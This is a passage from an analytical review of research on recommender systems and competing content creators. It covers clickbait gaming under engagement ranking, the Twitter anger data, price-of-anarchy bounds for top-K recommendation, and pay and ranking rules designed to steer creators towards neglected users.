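More competition doesn't help users here. When gaming is free, raising the number of creators to ten lowers the average quality users see from 0.67 to 0.53. Creators together spend one unit on average, the user's full value to them, and with more creators a larger share of that spending goes into items nobody sees.

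### Why costlier gaming can lower quality

In the table, raising γ from 0 to 0.5 cuts the quality users consume from 0.67 to 0.14. A creator will spend at most one unit on an item. At γ = 0, gaming uses none of that budget, so the whole unit can go into quality. At γ = 0.5, an item on the line with 1/3 of a unit of quality has 4/3 units of gaming, which use up the other 2/3 of the budget. The creator can't leave the gaming out, because the item would then lose to rivals that kept it.

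If users are more tolerant, quality can disappear entirely. At t = 5 and γ = 0.2, a creator can put its whole budget into gaming before users demand any quality.

Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms could improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, as Twitter did in 2023, since creators would no longer need to work out how to game them. But the last column of the table suggests that users wouldn't benefit, because extra gaming cancels out the extra quality. Users are slightly better off when gaming is harder, because some creators then do less gaming than users would accept. In the linear example with identical users, making gaming harder never lowers users' utility, even though it lowers quality.

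The model also assumes that gaming always takes less effort than quality. If a platform could push γ above 1, creators would get their engagement from quality alone. Average quality would return to 0.67, and users would get 1.67. A weak crackdown on clickbait could therefore reduce quality even though a strong enough one would restore it.

### Why users can do worse than under random recommendation

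If the platform picks at random among the acceptable items, creators gain nothing from quality or gaming, so they make no effort and users get a utility of α, which is 1 in the table. Under engagement ranking, creators do make an effort, but their competition drives users' utility down to zero or close to it. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when users are identical and α is positive, engagement ranking is worse for users than random recommendation. If α is zero or negative, users get zero either way.

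The result therefore depends on content made without effort being worth someone's time. That is plausible for friends' holiday photos, but much less so for investigative journalism. The random baseline is also better than a truly random feed, because the platform still screens out items with negative utility.

The value of α depends on what else the user could be doing. If a rival service improved enough to lower α from 1 to 0, users would refuse some items they used to accept. At γ = 0.5, the average quality of the items they consume would rise from 0.14 to 0.44.

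When users differ in their tolerance for clickbait, engagement ranking can serve them better than random recommendation. If gaming takes no effort, the users whom creators target get no net benefit, but a more tolerant user who sees the same item still gets some. The paper constructs examples with two types of user in which engagement ranking does better than random recommendation, and others in which it does worse.

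### Why engagement ranking can yield less engagement

Ranking a fixed set of items by engagement produces the most engagement possible. If creators adapt to the ranking and users differ enough in their tolerance for gaming, another ranking can produce more.

Suppose that gaming is free and α is 1. Half of the users have almost no tolerance, and the other half have a tolerance of 0.5. Any noticeable gaming puts off the intolerant users, so each of two creators has to decide which group to aim for. In equilibrium, each is equally likely to aim for either:

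- A creator aiming for the intolerant users makes an item with quality between 0 and 0.5 and almost no gaming.
- A creator aiming for the tolerant users makes an item with quality between 0 and 0.25 and gaming between 0.5 and 0.625.

Neither creator has much reason to invest, because half the time its rival aims for the other group, and an item made for tolerant users can never win more than half the audience. A quarter of the time, both creators aim for tolerant users, so intolerant users find nothing they will accept. Average engagement is 0.41 per user.

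If the platform ranks by quality instead, a single item can win every user. Creators then choose qualities up to 1, and average engagement is 0.67 even though no creator uses gaming. The gap in quality between the two rankings grows with the number of groups. Immorlica and colleagues construct cases with N groups in which users consume an average quality of at most 1/N under engagement ranking and 2/3 under quality ranking.

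These examples deliberately use low tolerances so that gaming can't generate much engagement. If the two groups had tolerances of 1 and 4, engagement ranking would produce engagement of 2.55 per user, far above the 0.67 from quality ranking. When users are identical, engagement ranking always produces at least as much engagement as quality ranking. A platform whose users tolerate a lot of clickbait therefore has little commercial reason to switch to quality ranking. It also can't observe quality directly, so it would have to estimate it, perhaps from occasional user surveys.

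### The Twitter test

Immorlica and colleagues tested whether quality and gaming rise together using data from *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, that study collected the first ten tweets from each participant's engagement-ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants rated how angry each tweet's author seemed, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely". The sample consists of 1,730 responses from 806 people, some of whom took part up to four times, although Immorlica and colleagues describe it as 1,730 participants.

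The test uses the author's anger to stand for gaming and the number of favourites (likes) to stand for quality. The rank correlations between the two were:

| Tweets | Engagement feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.131 | 0.086 |
| Political | 0.092 | 0.138 |
| Non-political | 0.048 | 0.004 |

The correlations are weak, though all but the last are statistically significant. Even at 0.131, anger accounts for less than 2% of the variation in how tweets rank by favourites. Noise may partly explain this, since one person's "somewhat angry" can be another's "extremely angry". In the engagement feed, however, the correlation is higher for all tweets than for political or non-political tweets alone. Some of that correlation must therefore come from differences between the two kinds of tweet, and doesn't show that angrier tweets on the same kind of subject rank higher by favourites.

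A bigger problem is that favourites are a form of engagement. In the model, gaming raises engagement by assumption. If favourites measure engagement rather than quality, they would rise with anger even if creators chose quality and gaming independently. The ranking could add to this effect by showing angry tweets to more people, who can then favourite them. The chronological feed doesn't remove the problem, because users may have favourited its tweets after seeing them in the engagement feed.

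Immorlica and colleagues also report that favourites correlate positively with many of the other emotions in the data, including positive ones such as happiness. Expressing happiness is unlikely to be a gaming tactic, so users may favourite emotional tweets of all kinds.

The theory also doesn't clearly predict a positive correlation on a platform as varied as Twitter. The proof that quality and gaming rise together across all items assumes identical users. When tolerance varies, quality and gaming rise together along a separate line for each kind of user, but the overall correlation can be negative. This happens in the two-group example above, where higher-quality items mostly have less gaming. The Twitter result is compatible with the model, but also with many other explanations, and a negative result wouldn't have refuted the model.

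A better test would need a measure of quality that doesn't depend on popularity, such as an independent check of accuracy. The same survey also asked participants, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Their answers are closer to the model's user utility than favourites are.

### Users who stay longer than they want to

The linear example is closely related to Kleinberg and colleagues' two-selves model, in which the impulsive self keeps the user scrolling with probability p. They call p the moreishness of the content. The content also has a span, s, which is the probability after each item that the thoughtful self still wants more. While the thoughtful self is interested, an item is worth v on average, and the time it takes is worth W. Afterwards, an item is worth nothing and still takes up time. This gives:

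- expected session length = 1/(1 − s) + p/(1 − p)
- expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − s) − W × p/(1 − p)

The thoughtful self opens the app only if expected utility is not negative.

Suppose v = 3, W = 1 and s = 0.5. The user wants two items on average and gains 2 from each. If p = 0, the session lasts two items and is worth 4 to the user. At p = 0.5 it lasts three items and is worth 3, at p = 0.75 it lasts five and is worth 1, and at p = 0.8 it lasts six and is worth nothing. If the platform makes its content any more moreish, the user stops coming and the session length drops to zero.

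Moreish content isn't always worse for users, because it may also be more enjoyable. If an item's value rose with its moreishness, p, as 3 + 2p, the user's utility would rise from 4 at p = 0 to 5 at p = 0.5, then fall to zero at about p = 0.88. The platform would still record its longest sessions at that last point, where users gained nothing.

Immorlica and colleagues convert this model into their own by treating s/(1 − s) as quality and p/(1 − p) as gaming. Session length is then quality plus gaming plus one. Dividing utility by v − W gives quality − gaming/t + 1, where t = v/W − 1, which is the linear example with α = 1. In the numerical case, t is 2 and quality is 1, so users leave once gaming exceeds 4, which corresponds to p = 0.8.

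In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a well-meaning platform chooses the content, whereas creators choose it in Immorlica and colleagues' model. Users in the second model can therefore gain nothing even if no single creator controls the feed.

### Do users foresee the harm, and does the platform know?

In both models, the threat of users leaving limits gaming. Immorlica and colleagues assume that users can judge an item before consuming it, and acknowledge that this isn't always true. The assumption is especially awkward for clickbait, which relies on readers being unable to tell what is behind a misleading headline.

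If users accepted whatever they were shown and the platform didn't screen it, creators would have no reason to invest in quality. At t = 1, α = 1 and γ = 0.5, the item shown would have no quality and 1.33 units of gaming on average. Users would get −0.33 instead of 0.08. Quality and gaming would also no longer be linked, because creators add quality only to stop users from refusing the item.

Users may instead learn from experience and leave a platform that keeps disappointing them. Kleinberg and colleagues assume something like this, since their user only needs to know roughly what a visit is worth. But when users leave, every creator on the platform loses part of their audience, including those who didn't cause the disappointment.

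Suppose ten creators supply equal shares of a feed, each with a moreishness of 0.75. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the moreishness of a mixed feed is the average of its parts. If one creator raises their moreishness to 0.95, the average rises only to 0.77. With the numbers above, a visit is still worth about 0.65, so the user keeps coming. If all ten do the same, the user leaves. Each creator has little reason to hold back, so the limit on gaming is probably weaker in a shared feed than in Immorlica and colleagues' model, where the platform screens each item separately.

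The evidence is mixed on whether people stop using a platform when it makes them worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media appeared no less happy, and some appeared happier. A model in which competition pushes utility close to zero fits the finding that people were no less happy. But those who became happier had presumably stayed despite negative utility, which the model rules out. People also seem to value much of what they see. On a scale from −1 (don't want to see tweets like this) to 1 (do), participants in the Twitter study gave an average of about 0.5 in both feeds. Overall, they very slightly preferred the engagement-ranked tweets, though not the political ones. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because someone can want to see each tweet and still regret the time spent reading them.

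To screen items, the platform also has to know whether each one would give a particular user negative utility. Immorlica and colleagues point out that a model that predicts clicks could provide an estimate, because in their setting users click only on items they expect to be worth it. But if headlines fool users, predicted clicks will be high for the items the platform ought to remove. Kleinberg and colleagues instead assume that the platform sees how long users stay but not whether they are glad they did. The platform then can't screen items, and users' own decisions to leave are the only limit on gaming.

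## How much welfare competition among creators can cost

When creators can game a ranking, competition among them can leave users with almost no benefit. The damage is limited if engagement accurately measures what users get out of content. In *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2023) study a platform that shows each user the K best-matching items. They prove that when creators compete for engagement, welfare is always more than half of the best achievable. This is probably the strongest formal case that competition among creators does limited harm.

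### Users who choose from a short list

Every item has a relevance score between 0 and 1 for each user. The platform knows these scores and lists the K highest. The user's own taste is partly random, so a random amount, zero on average, gets added to each score, and the user picks the item with the highest total. Yao and colleagues draw the random amounts from a Gumbel distribution, which economists often use because it gives simple formulas. The chance of picking each item then follows the softmax formula from the exposure game, with the amount of randomness, β, as the temperature. Here, though, the randomness comes from the user and the list itself is fixed. If σ is an item's score, then

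user's expected utility = β × ln Σ_k exp(σ_k/β)

where the sum runs over the K items on the list.

A creator's reward is the utility users get from its item, where utility stands for engagement such as watch time. Suppose β is 0.1 and a list has two items, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6. The user picks the higher-scoring item 95% of the time and has an expected utility of 0.905. The two creators receive rewards of 0.862 and 0.043, which add up to 0.905. In this model, creators' total reward always equals users' total utility, and the proof depends on this equality.

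### The limit

The price of anarchy is below 1 + 1/c(β, K), where

c(β, K) = [B × ln(B + K − 1)] ÷ [(B + K − 1) × ln((B + K − 1)/K)], with B = exp(1/β).

With β = 0.1 and K = 1, c is exactly 1 and the limit is 2.00. With K = 5, c is 1.19 and the limit is 1.84. The table lists a few more cases.

| Items shown (K) | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1.84 | 1.52 | 1.38 |
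| 10 | 1.77 | 1.39 | 1.28 |

Longer lists and more randomness in users' choices both lower the limit, though randomness makes no difference when the user has only one item to choose from. At a ratio of 1.84, competition could still destroy up to 46% of the achievable welfare.

Even a simple game can lose nearly half of the possible welfare. Suppose one user wants sports and another wants travel, and the platform shows each of them one item. Creator A can make a sports video that scores 1 with the sports fan or a travel video that scores 0.95 with the travel fan. Creator B can make only a sports video, which scores 0.95. A chooses sports because it scores slightly higher. B then earns nothing, the travel fan gets nothing and total welfare is 1. If A had made the travel video, welfare would have been 1.9. Moving both 0.95 scores closer to 1 brings the ratio of best possible to actual welfare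 as close to 2 as we like, so no bound below 2 could hold for all games with K = 1. Yao and colleagues' worst case has n creators and a ratio of 2 − 1/n.

The simulations produced milder cases. The worst ratios at K = 1 ranged from 1.33 to 1.72, which means losses of 25% to 42%. Simulations can miss the worst cases, so these figures are better evidence of how often creators get near the limit than of whether they can.

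### Why the loss can't be larger

In the example, A earns 1 from the sports video but adds only 0.05 to welfare, because the sports fan would otherwise have watched B's. The proof compares what creators earn with what they add to welfare.

An item adds less value as the pool of other items grows. A new item pushes the weakest item off a user's list. In a larger pool, the weakest item and the rest of the list are at least as good as before, so the new item makes less difference. Mathematicians call this property submodularity.

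A creator also always earns at least as much as their item adds to welfare. With K = 1, an item that scores 0.9 and replaces one that scores 0.6 adds 0.3 to the user's utility, but its creator earns 0.9. More precisely, when there are more than K creators, the creator earns at least c times what the item adds.

Now take any equilibrium and call its total welfare W, and call the planner's best W*. Imagine each creator in turn switching, alone, to the item the planner would have given it. Then:

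1. No creator gains from its switch, so W, which is the creators' total earnings, is at least the sum of what they would earn from these separate switches.
2. Each of them would earn at least c times what its new item would add.
3. Because additions shrink as the pool grows, the separate additions sum to at least what the planner's items would add if they all joined the existing pool together. That is at least W* − W.

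So W ≥ c × (W* − W), which rearranges to W*/W ≤ 1 + 1/c. The argument holds whatever items each creator can make and however tastes are distributed. It doesn't require vectors of length 1 or a particular cost curve, so it is much more general than the results on specialisation.

The value of c comes from the least favourable list, which for β = 0.1 and K = 5 has one item scoring 1 and four scoring 0. The good item's creator earns almost exactly 1. Without that item, the user would still get 0.16 from a list of five items scoring 0, so the item adds 0.84 and c is 1/0.84, or 1.19.

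There is some reason to doubt that 0.16. It equals β × ln K, the minimum welfare that Yao and colleagues' formula gives every user whatever the platform shows, on the reasoning that one of five irrelevant videos may happen to suit the user's mood. Competition among creators can't reduce this minimum, so the larger it is, the smaller the relative loss looks. At β = 1 and K = 5, it makes up 1.61 of a maximum welfare of 2.61. The first row of the table is a better guide for readers who doubt that irrelevant videos are worth so much.

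### Creators who learn by trial and error

Many creator games have no pure equilibrium, and real creators don't compute mixed ones. They try things and do more of what worked. Yao and colleagues' result also covers creators who learn this way, provided that their average regret approaches zero over time. A creator's average regret is how much more they would have earned, on average, by sticking throughout with the single item that turned out best. Some simple learning methods push it towards zero even if the creator has never seen the ranking formula.

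The proof carries over because it compares a creator's earnings only with those from one fixed alternative, the planner's choice. Creators with no regret did at least as well on average as they would have with that alternative, so the same steps give the same limit for welfare averaged over time, even if creators' choices never settle. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), researchers noticed after about a decade of such proofs, in areas from road traffic to auctions, that many shared this structure, and that any limit proved this way extends to learners. *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms* (2012) gives the general form of the guarantee. For creators who still have some regret, Yao and colleagues' formal statement divides the remaining regret by ln K. That version requires K to be at least 2, because ln K is zero for a single recommendation.

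The rock-paper-scissors items described earlier show that endless change can be harmless. Each item gives its three users 0.9, 0.6 and 0, in a different order. With two creators, one recommendation per user and engagement pay, the creator with the losing item earns 0.9 and can earn 1.5 by switching to the item that beats its rival's. The other creator then does the same, and the switching never ends. But the two creators always make different items, so users get a total of 2.4, the most that two items can provide. If the creators chose at random instead, they would make the same item a third of the time and welfare would average 2.1, making the maximum 1.14 times the average.

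*Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) reaches a similarly hopeful conclusion with a different model, in which competition gives producers who use AI a reason to make different content from their rivals.

### Earlier limits

Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2017) had already found a limit of about 2 in *Shapley Facility Location Games*. They assume that each user draws a random satisfaction threshold between 0 and 1 and picks at random among the items that meet it, or picks nothing if none does. Creators earn one unit per user who picks them. These games always have a pure equilibrium, and with n creators the price of anarchy is at most 2 − 1/n. The randomness also keeps two sellers on Hotelling's street from meeting in the middle, and they instead stand three eighths and five eighths of the way along it.

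With two creators the limit is 1.5, and a simple case with two fans reaches it. Each creator can make a specialised item, which one fan scores at 1 and the other at 0, or a bland item, which both fans score at 2/3. If both creators make the bland item, each earns 2/3. A creator who switches to a specialised item still earns 2/3, because it is chosen by its fan half the time when the fan's threshold is below 2/3 and every time when the threshold is above. So neither has a reason to switch, and total welfare is 4/3, when it would be 2 if each creator specialised for a different fan.

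Welfare in that paper is the expected number of users who pick something, which is also the creators' total income. It doesn't measure how satisfied users are with what they pick. The Shapley mediator, which Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz proposed in 2018, uses the same threshold rule to decide what to show, and the same limit of 2 − 1/n applies to creators' income. For users' satisfaction, there is no limit if an empty slot is worth nothing to them. Suppose the only item available is worth 0.01 to the only user. The mediator shows it 1% of the time, so the user expects 0.0001, while always showing it would give them 100 times as much. If an empty slot instead leaves the user with an app's own content, worth 1, the ratio is at most 4, and is about 1.76 in numerical calculations for up to 50,000 creators.

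Ben-Porat, Goren and colleagues (2018), in *From Recommendation Systems to Facility Location Games*, collect the results for users spread evenly along a line, where each user gets the nearest item and creators earn exposure. The average distance between users and their items in the worst equilibrium is up to twice the lowest achievable. With ten creators, a planner minimizing this distance would space them evenly, for an average of 1/40 of the line's length. In the worst equilibrium, the creators pair up at five points, so half the items are duplicates and the average is 1/20. Even the best equilibrium has an average of 1/32.

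### When pay depends on exposure

Although the creators on that line earn exposure, the loss is still limited, because all users on the line gain equally from a good match, so content that reaches many people can't be nearly worthless to all of them. This limit no longer holds once some users care much more than others about a good match. Yao and colleagues prove this with a two-user example that is nearly the same as one Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz used in 2018.

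In a simple example, a platform has 100 users and two creators, who can each make either a compilation of funny clips or a serious astronomy video. Ninety of the users are casual viewers who will watch any compilation but get only 0.02 units of welfare each from it, and nothing from astronomy. The other ten are astronomy enthusiasts who get 1 unit each from an astronomy video and nothing from the clips. The platform shows each user one video, the best match available.

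If pay depends on exposure, both creators make clips and reach 50 users each, because the enthusiasts see clips too when there is nothing better. A creator who switched to astronomy would reach only ten. Total welfare is 90 × 0.02 = 1.8. A planner would assign one creator to clips and the other to astronomy, for a total of 11.8.

If pay depends on engagement, each creator earns 0.9 when both make clips, and either could earn 10 by switching to astronomy alone, so one switches. The other then earns 1.8 from clips but could earn 5 by sharing the astronomy enthusiasts, so it switches too.

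| Pay | What the two creators make | Casual viewers' total | Enthusiasts' total | Welfare | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Clips, clips | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 6.56 |
| Engagement | Astronomy, astronomy | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1.18 |
| (Planner) | Clips, astronomy | 1.8 | 10 | 11.8 | |

If the clips were worth 0.002 to each casual viewer, the ratio would be about 57 under exposure pay and would fall to 1.02 under engagement pay. Under exposure pay, the ratio grows without limit as the clips' value to casual viewers approaches zero.

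The step of the proof that ties a creator's earnings to what they add to welfare fails when creators are paid for exposure. The second creator of clips reaches 50 users while adding nothing to welfare, whereas an astronomy video would add 10 to welfare but reach only 10 users.

In the engagement row, however, ninety of the hundred users get nothing. This barely raises the price of anarchy, because the ratio is based on total utility across users and the casual viewers had little utility to lose. A platform can therefore have a low ratio while ignoring most of its audience, at least when that audience is hard to engage deeply.

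The loss under exposure pay is unlimited only if the platform shows one item or users' tastes have almost no randomness. With β = 0.1 and K = 5, Yao and colleagues' formula puts each user's utility between 0.16 and 1.16, so the ratio can't exceed 7.2 under any pay scheme. That limit is still far above the limit of 1.84 that engagement pay guarantees. Researchers have since designed reward rules meant to improve on both schemes.

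### How far to trust the limit

The result treats engagement as welfare. If creators can raise engagement with misleading headlines, the proof shows only that competition keeps engagement high. The previous section's models show that high engagement may be worth little to users.

The model also assumes that making better content costs creators nothing. *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* includes a cost of quality and has creators earn one unit per recommendation. With costs like these, a creator may refuse the planner's item because it is too expensive to make, so comparing earnings alone is no longer enough to tell whether a creator would switch.

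The model also assumes that the platform knows what every user likes. *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2025) uses a similar model in which the platform has to estimate tastes from noisy ratings. To avoid fitting the noise, engineers usually shrink such estimates towards zero, which is called regularisation. Strong regularisation makes the estimates steadier but misses some of what is particular to each user. The paper finds that the platform should generally regularise less when creators adapt than when the catalogue is fixed. It proves this under some conditions for a single user who prefers popular content, and experiments on MovieLens and Amazon ratings agree. For a user who prefers niche content, weak regularisation is best whether or not creators adapt. A plausible reason to regularise less when creators adapt is that a wrong estimate then does more damage, because it affects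 what they make as well as what the platform shows.

Wang and colleagues compare the best settings with and without adaptation. This comparison is closer to the forecast benchmark than the price of anarchy is. Yao and colleagues compare the equilibrium with a planner's best outcome on a single platform that users can't leave for a rival. To learn how wrong its own tests might be, a platform needs a different comparison.

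The limit answers part of that question. As long as creators can still make what they make now, the planner could choose today's content, so a forecast based on it can't exceed the planner's best. At β = 0.1 and K = 5, if a test with fixed content predicts 100 units of welfare, competition under engagement pay will therefore leave at least 54. The outcome can also be much better than the forecast. If today's creators make only things that nobody wants, the forecast at these settings is 0.16 per user, and the outcome after they adapt could be as high as 1.16, about seven times the forecast. With only one recommendation per user, the forecast could be close to zero, and the ratio of outcome to forecast then has no upper bound.

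## Ranking and pay rules that anticipate creators' responses

The limit in the previous section applies to a platform that shows the best matches and pays for engagement. A platform that expects creators to adapt can instead choose its rules based on the content they will lead creators to make. In theory, the right pay rule makes the best possible outcome stable, so the whole loss can disappear. Designing such a rule requires information platforms may not have, and a live test of a related method raised likes per view by only about 1%.

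### Getting creators to settle

The Shapley mediator of Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz reduces what creators gain from narrowly beating a rival. It sets a random satisfaction threshold, picks at random among the items that meet it, and shows nothing if none does. It is named after the Shapley value, which divides the proceeds of joint work according to how much each person adds on average.

In the example from the first section, creator 1 chose an item that narrowly beat its rival's, and users got a total satisfaction of 2.0 when 2.6 was possible. Under the Shapley mediator, that item would reach only 0.7 users on average, while creator 1's other item would reach 1.6, so creator 1 makes the other item, which is better for users overall. Total satisfaction rises to 2.145, which recovers about a quarter of the loss. It stays below 2.6 because the system sometimes shows users the worse of the two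 creators' items, or nothing at all.

Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz prove that creators who keep making profitable switches always reach an equilibrium under this rule. They also prove it is the only rule that guarantees an equilibrium, meets their fairness conditions, and shows an item with probability equal to the user's satisfaction with the best available item.

Leaving slots empty sacrifices a lot for stability. In *On the Power of Strategic Corpus Enrichment in Content Creation Games*, Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz (2025) instead keep the best-match ranking and have the platform add a few fixed documents of its own. Suppose two publishers each write one document and divide its length among four topics. For each topic, the ranking shows the document that devotes the largest share to it. If the publishers cover different pairs of topics, giving half a document to each topic, either can cut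 its own two topics to almost nothing without losing them and use the space to win a third topic.

Now the platform adds two documents that together devote a share of 0.3 to each topic. A publisher has to keep at least 0.3 on each of its own two topics and needs 0.5 just to tie for a third topic. That adds up to 1.1, more than a whole document, so neither publisher changes its document. The platform's documents work like the reserve price in an auction. They never rank first, so the publishers lose no exposure.

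The main theorem is that the platform never needs more documents than there are publishers, however many topics there are. The paper measures user welfare by the coverage of the worst-covered topic, and the equilibria it constructs make that coverage as good as possible. If the bar is the same for every topic, publishers can often reach equilibrium by taking turns improving their documents. Setting different bars can reduce the number of documents needed (from three to one with four publishers and five topics), but the publishers may then cycle forever.

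### Paying creators for what they add

The Shapley mediator changes what users see to change what creators earn. A platform that pays creators can instead change only the pay and keep showing users the best matches. *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) begins by showing the limits of ordinary pay rules. These rules give nothing for worthless content, pay better content at least as much as worse content, and never pay a creator more because a rival improved. They are also monotone, meaning the total paid to all creators never falls when one of them improves. Pay for exposure and pay for engagement both fit this description.

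Suppose a platform shows each of its 20 users one item. Eleven users want sports, and the other nine each want a different niche topic. Ten creators each choose one topic. A user with only one good item available generates $1 for that item's creator. Under a monotone rule, a user with ten good items must generate at least $1 in total for their creators. If all ten creators make sports content, they share at least $11, or $1.10 each. A creator who moved to a niche would earn $1, so they all stay in sports. Only 11 users get what they want, although the ten creators could serve all 20 if each chose a different topic.

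This is the only equilibrium under any rule of this kind. When the platform shows K items, welfare in large games with the same pattern is at most about K/(K + 1) of the best achievable, which is half for one item and five sixths for five. With one item, no such rule can guarantee more than half, which engagement pay already guarantees.

Yao and colleagues solve this by letting total pay fall when a topic becomes crowded. If the platform shows one item, the creator of the best item earns the difference between its score and the runner-up's. Ten equally good sports creators earn nothing, so each has a reason to look for an unserved niche. In equilibrium, all 20 users get what they want.

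For longer lists, the rule also accounts for how much attention users give each position. Each creator's pay equals what users would lose if that creator's item disappeared. Under ordinary engagement pay, creators can earn much more than the value they add, which caused the loss described in the previous section.

When a creator switches items, its profit changes by the same amount as total welfare, counting production costs. This leads to the main theorem, that a pure equilibrium always exists and at least one achieves the best possible welfare. In the Shapley mediator example, creator 1 would earn 0.8 from the item that is better for users and 0.2 from the other, and users would get the full 2.6.

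Other equilibria can be much worse. Suppose creator A's travel videos score 1 with a travel fan and its sports videos score 0.6 with a sports fan, while creator B's scores are the reverse. If A makes sports videos and B makes travel videos, total welfare is 1.2. When creators are paid only for what they add, A earns 0.6 and would earn only 0.4 by switching to travel, because B already offers the travel fan 0.6. B is in the same position, so neither switches, although swapping topics would raise welfare to 2. Under ordinary engagement pay, A would earn 1 from travel and would switch. B would then lose its audience and move to sports. Paying only for what creators add can therefore keep a weaker creator in a topic where ordinary pay would displace it.

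In simulations with ten creators, this family of rules produced more welfare than exposure pay or engagement pay, mainly by serving smaller groups of users better. The advantage shrank when creators faced a cost for leaving their usual topics.

### Steering creators towards neglected users

Creators also can't see which users lack good content. In *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators*, Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024) simulated creators who tried small changes and kept those that raised their reward. In one example, one user was at the centre of a map and four others were around the edge. The best arrangement was for each of the five creators to serve a different user, but two stayed at the centre and another stopped between two of the outer users, serving neither well. When the platform halved the reward for serving the central user, creators moved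 out to the neglected users.

The general method gives each group of users a weight and regularly multiplies it by exp(−α × the group's average satisfaction), where α sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.5, each update raises the weight of a group with satisfaction 0.3 by 35% relative to a group with satisfaction 0.9. The platform can use the weights to increase the pay for serving neglected groups, or to show those groups a wider range of content so that more creators discover them. Yao and colleagues prove that a small adjustment raises welfare if there are enough creators and users' tastes are unrelated. For realistic tastes, the evidence comes from simulations and a live test.

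The three-week test ran on a leading short-video platform, where users normally saw a new video only if it was in the top 1% for predicted relevance to them. The test relaxed this cutoff for groups with higher weights, to the top 90% at most. Each arm paired 3% of creators with 3% of users, and those users saw only those creators' videos. This restricted everyone's choice but kept creators' reactions inside the arm that caused them.

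Likes per view rose by 1.13%, and the average number of topics each user watched rose by 0.71%. Compared with the control arm, the number of popular creators active each day was 0.2% lower in the first week, 0.24% higher in the second and 0.48% higher in the third.

Yao and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that creators made more content for niche groups. But showing people different videos can change how many they like even if no creator reacts, and the paper doesn't report how the videos changed. The growth in active creators is suggestive, but it doesn't show what they made. The test also measured satisfaction by likes, so it could have missed any harm from gaming.

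### Quality and output

Creators respond to a ranking by changing their effort as well as their topics. *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* studies how often a platform should show items of each quality rank. Suppose there are three creators, and making an item of quality q takes effort q². If the platform always shows the best item, the paper's formulas give an average quality of 0.75 for what users see and 0.50 for everything creators make. If the platform splits exposure equally between the top two, the average for what users see falls to 0.62, but the overall average rises to 0.56 because a creator no longer has to come first to be shown.

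The paper proves that users benefit most when the platform always shows the best item. When cost rises faster than quality, average quality is highest if every creator except the last-placed one gets equal exposure. A platform that cares about both users' benefit and average quality should give the top item at least as much exposure as any other, the middle items equal exposure, and the last item none.

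The sharpness of the matching also affects how much creators produce. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) models creators who stick to one topic and choose how often to post. A creator's share of the traffic depends on how much they post and how well their work suits the user. Suppose two creators compete for one unit of traffic, the user rates A's work at 1 and B's at 0.5, and each unit of output costs as much to produce as one unit of traffic is worth. Sharpness is the inverse of the temperature used earlier, so when sharpness is zero, relevance has no effect on the creators' shares.

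| Sharpness | A's share of traffic | Satisfaction per visit | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 73% | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 95% | 0.98 | 0.09 |

At a sharpness of 6, B can gain little traffic by posting more, and A keeps nearly all the traffic even if it posts less. Yao and colleagues prove that when all users have the same tastes and creators differ in relevance, sharper matching always raises satisfaction but lowers total output beyond some point.

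In simulations with 200 creators and 1,000 users, tuning the matching to maximise satisfaction plus half of output raised the combined score by more than 20% compared with nearly exact matching. The best settings used more exploration for users who liked many creators and less for selective users. But the size of the gain depends on how much the platform values output, and in this model a larger supply doesn't make any single visit better. The model also fixes creators' topics, which rules out the pull towards the average user that heavy exploration creates in exposure games.

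### When creators follow the platform's estimate

Wang and colleagues found that platforms should generally regularise less when creators adapt, because of what then happens to an error in the estimate of a user's tastes. Suppose nine items are on a popular trend and one is on a niche topic, and the user values the trend at 0.8 and the niche at 0.6. Regularisation shrinks the niche estimate more because it rests on one rating instead of nine. Even with perfectly accurate ratings, regularisation of strength 1 lowers the trend estimate to 0.72 and the niche estimate to 0.30.

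With a fixed catalogue this error does no harm, because the system still recommends a trend item, which is the best one available and is worth 0.8 to the user. Creators who adapt will instead make the blend that the estimate describes. Out of a possible 1, that blend is worth 0.97 to the user at strength 1 and 0.88 at strength 10. Both values are higher than the fixed catalogue's 0.8, but the error now reduces what the user gets.

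Real ratings are noisy, so some regularisation can still help. In a simulated market where every user preferred the trend, the best regularisation strength was 10 or more when the catalogue was fixed and between 0 and 1 when creators adapted.

### Irrelevant videos that pay for better ones

The designs so far aim at stability, user satisfaction or a healthy supply of content. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* instead studies a monopoly platform that maximises advertising revenue. It finds that the platform may deliberately show people videos that aren't worth their time, because the extra audience motivates creators to make better ones. The paper calls this an attention subsidy.

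Suppose a platform has 100 sports fans, 100 travel fans and one creator for each topic. Watching a video takes time that a viewer values at 0.6, and creators add one unit of quality for every 100 viewers. If fans see only the video on their own topic, its quality is 1 and each viewer gains 0.4. If everyone sees both videos, the quality of each rises to 2. Each viewer then gets 2 from the video on their own topic and nothing from the other, gives up time worth 1.2, and gains 0.8.

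The platform can then take back the gain through advertisements. If it knows exactly what viewers value, it adds advertisements until they are indifferent between staying and leaving. If advertisements take as much of viewers' time as videos do, the subsidy doubles the amount of advertising each viewer will tolerate, from 0.67 to 1.33 units, and viewers gain nothing overall. If viewers' valuations are private, the platform can't capture the whole gain, but the content it chooses differs from what would be best for viewers, and it may drop niche categories.

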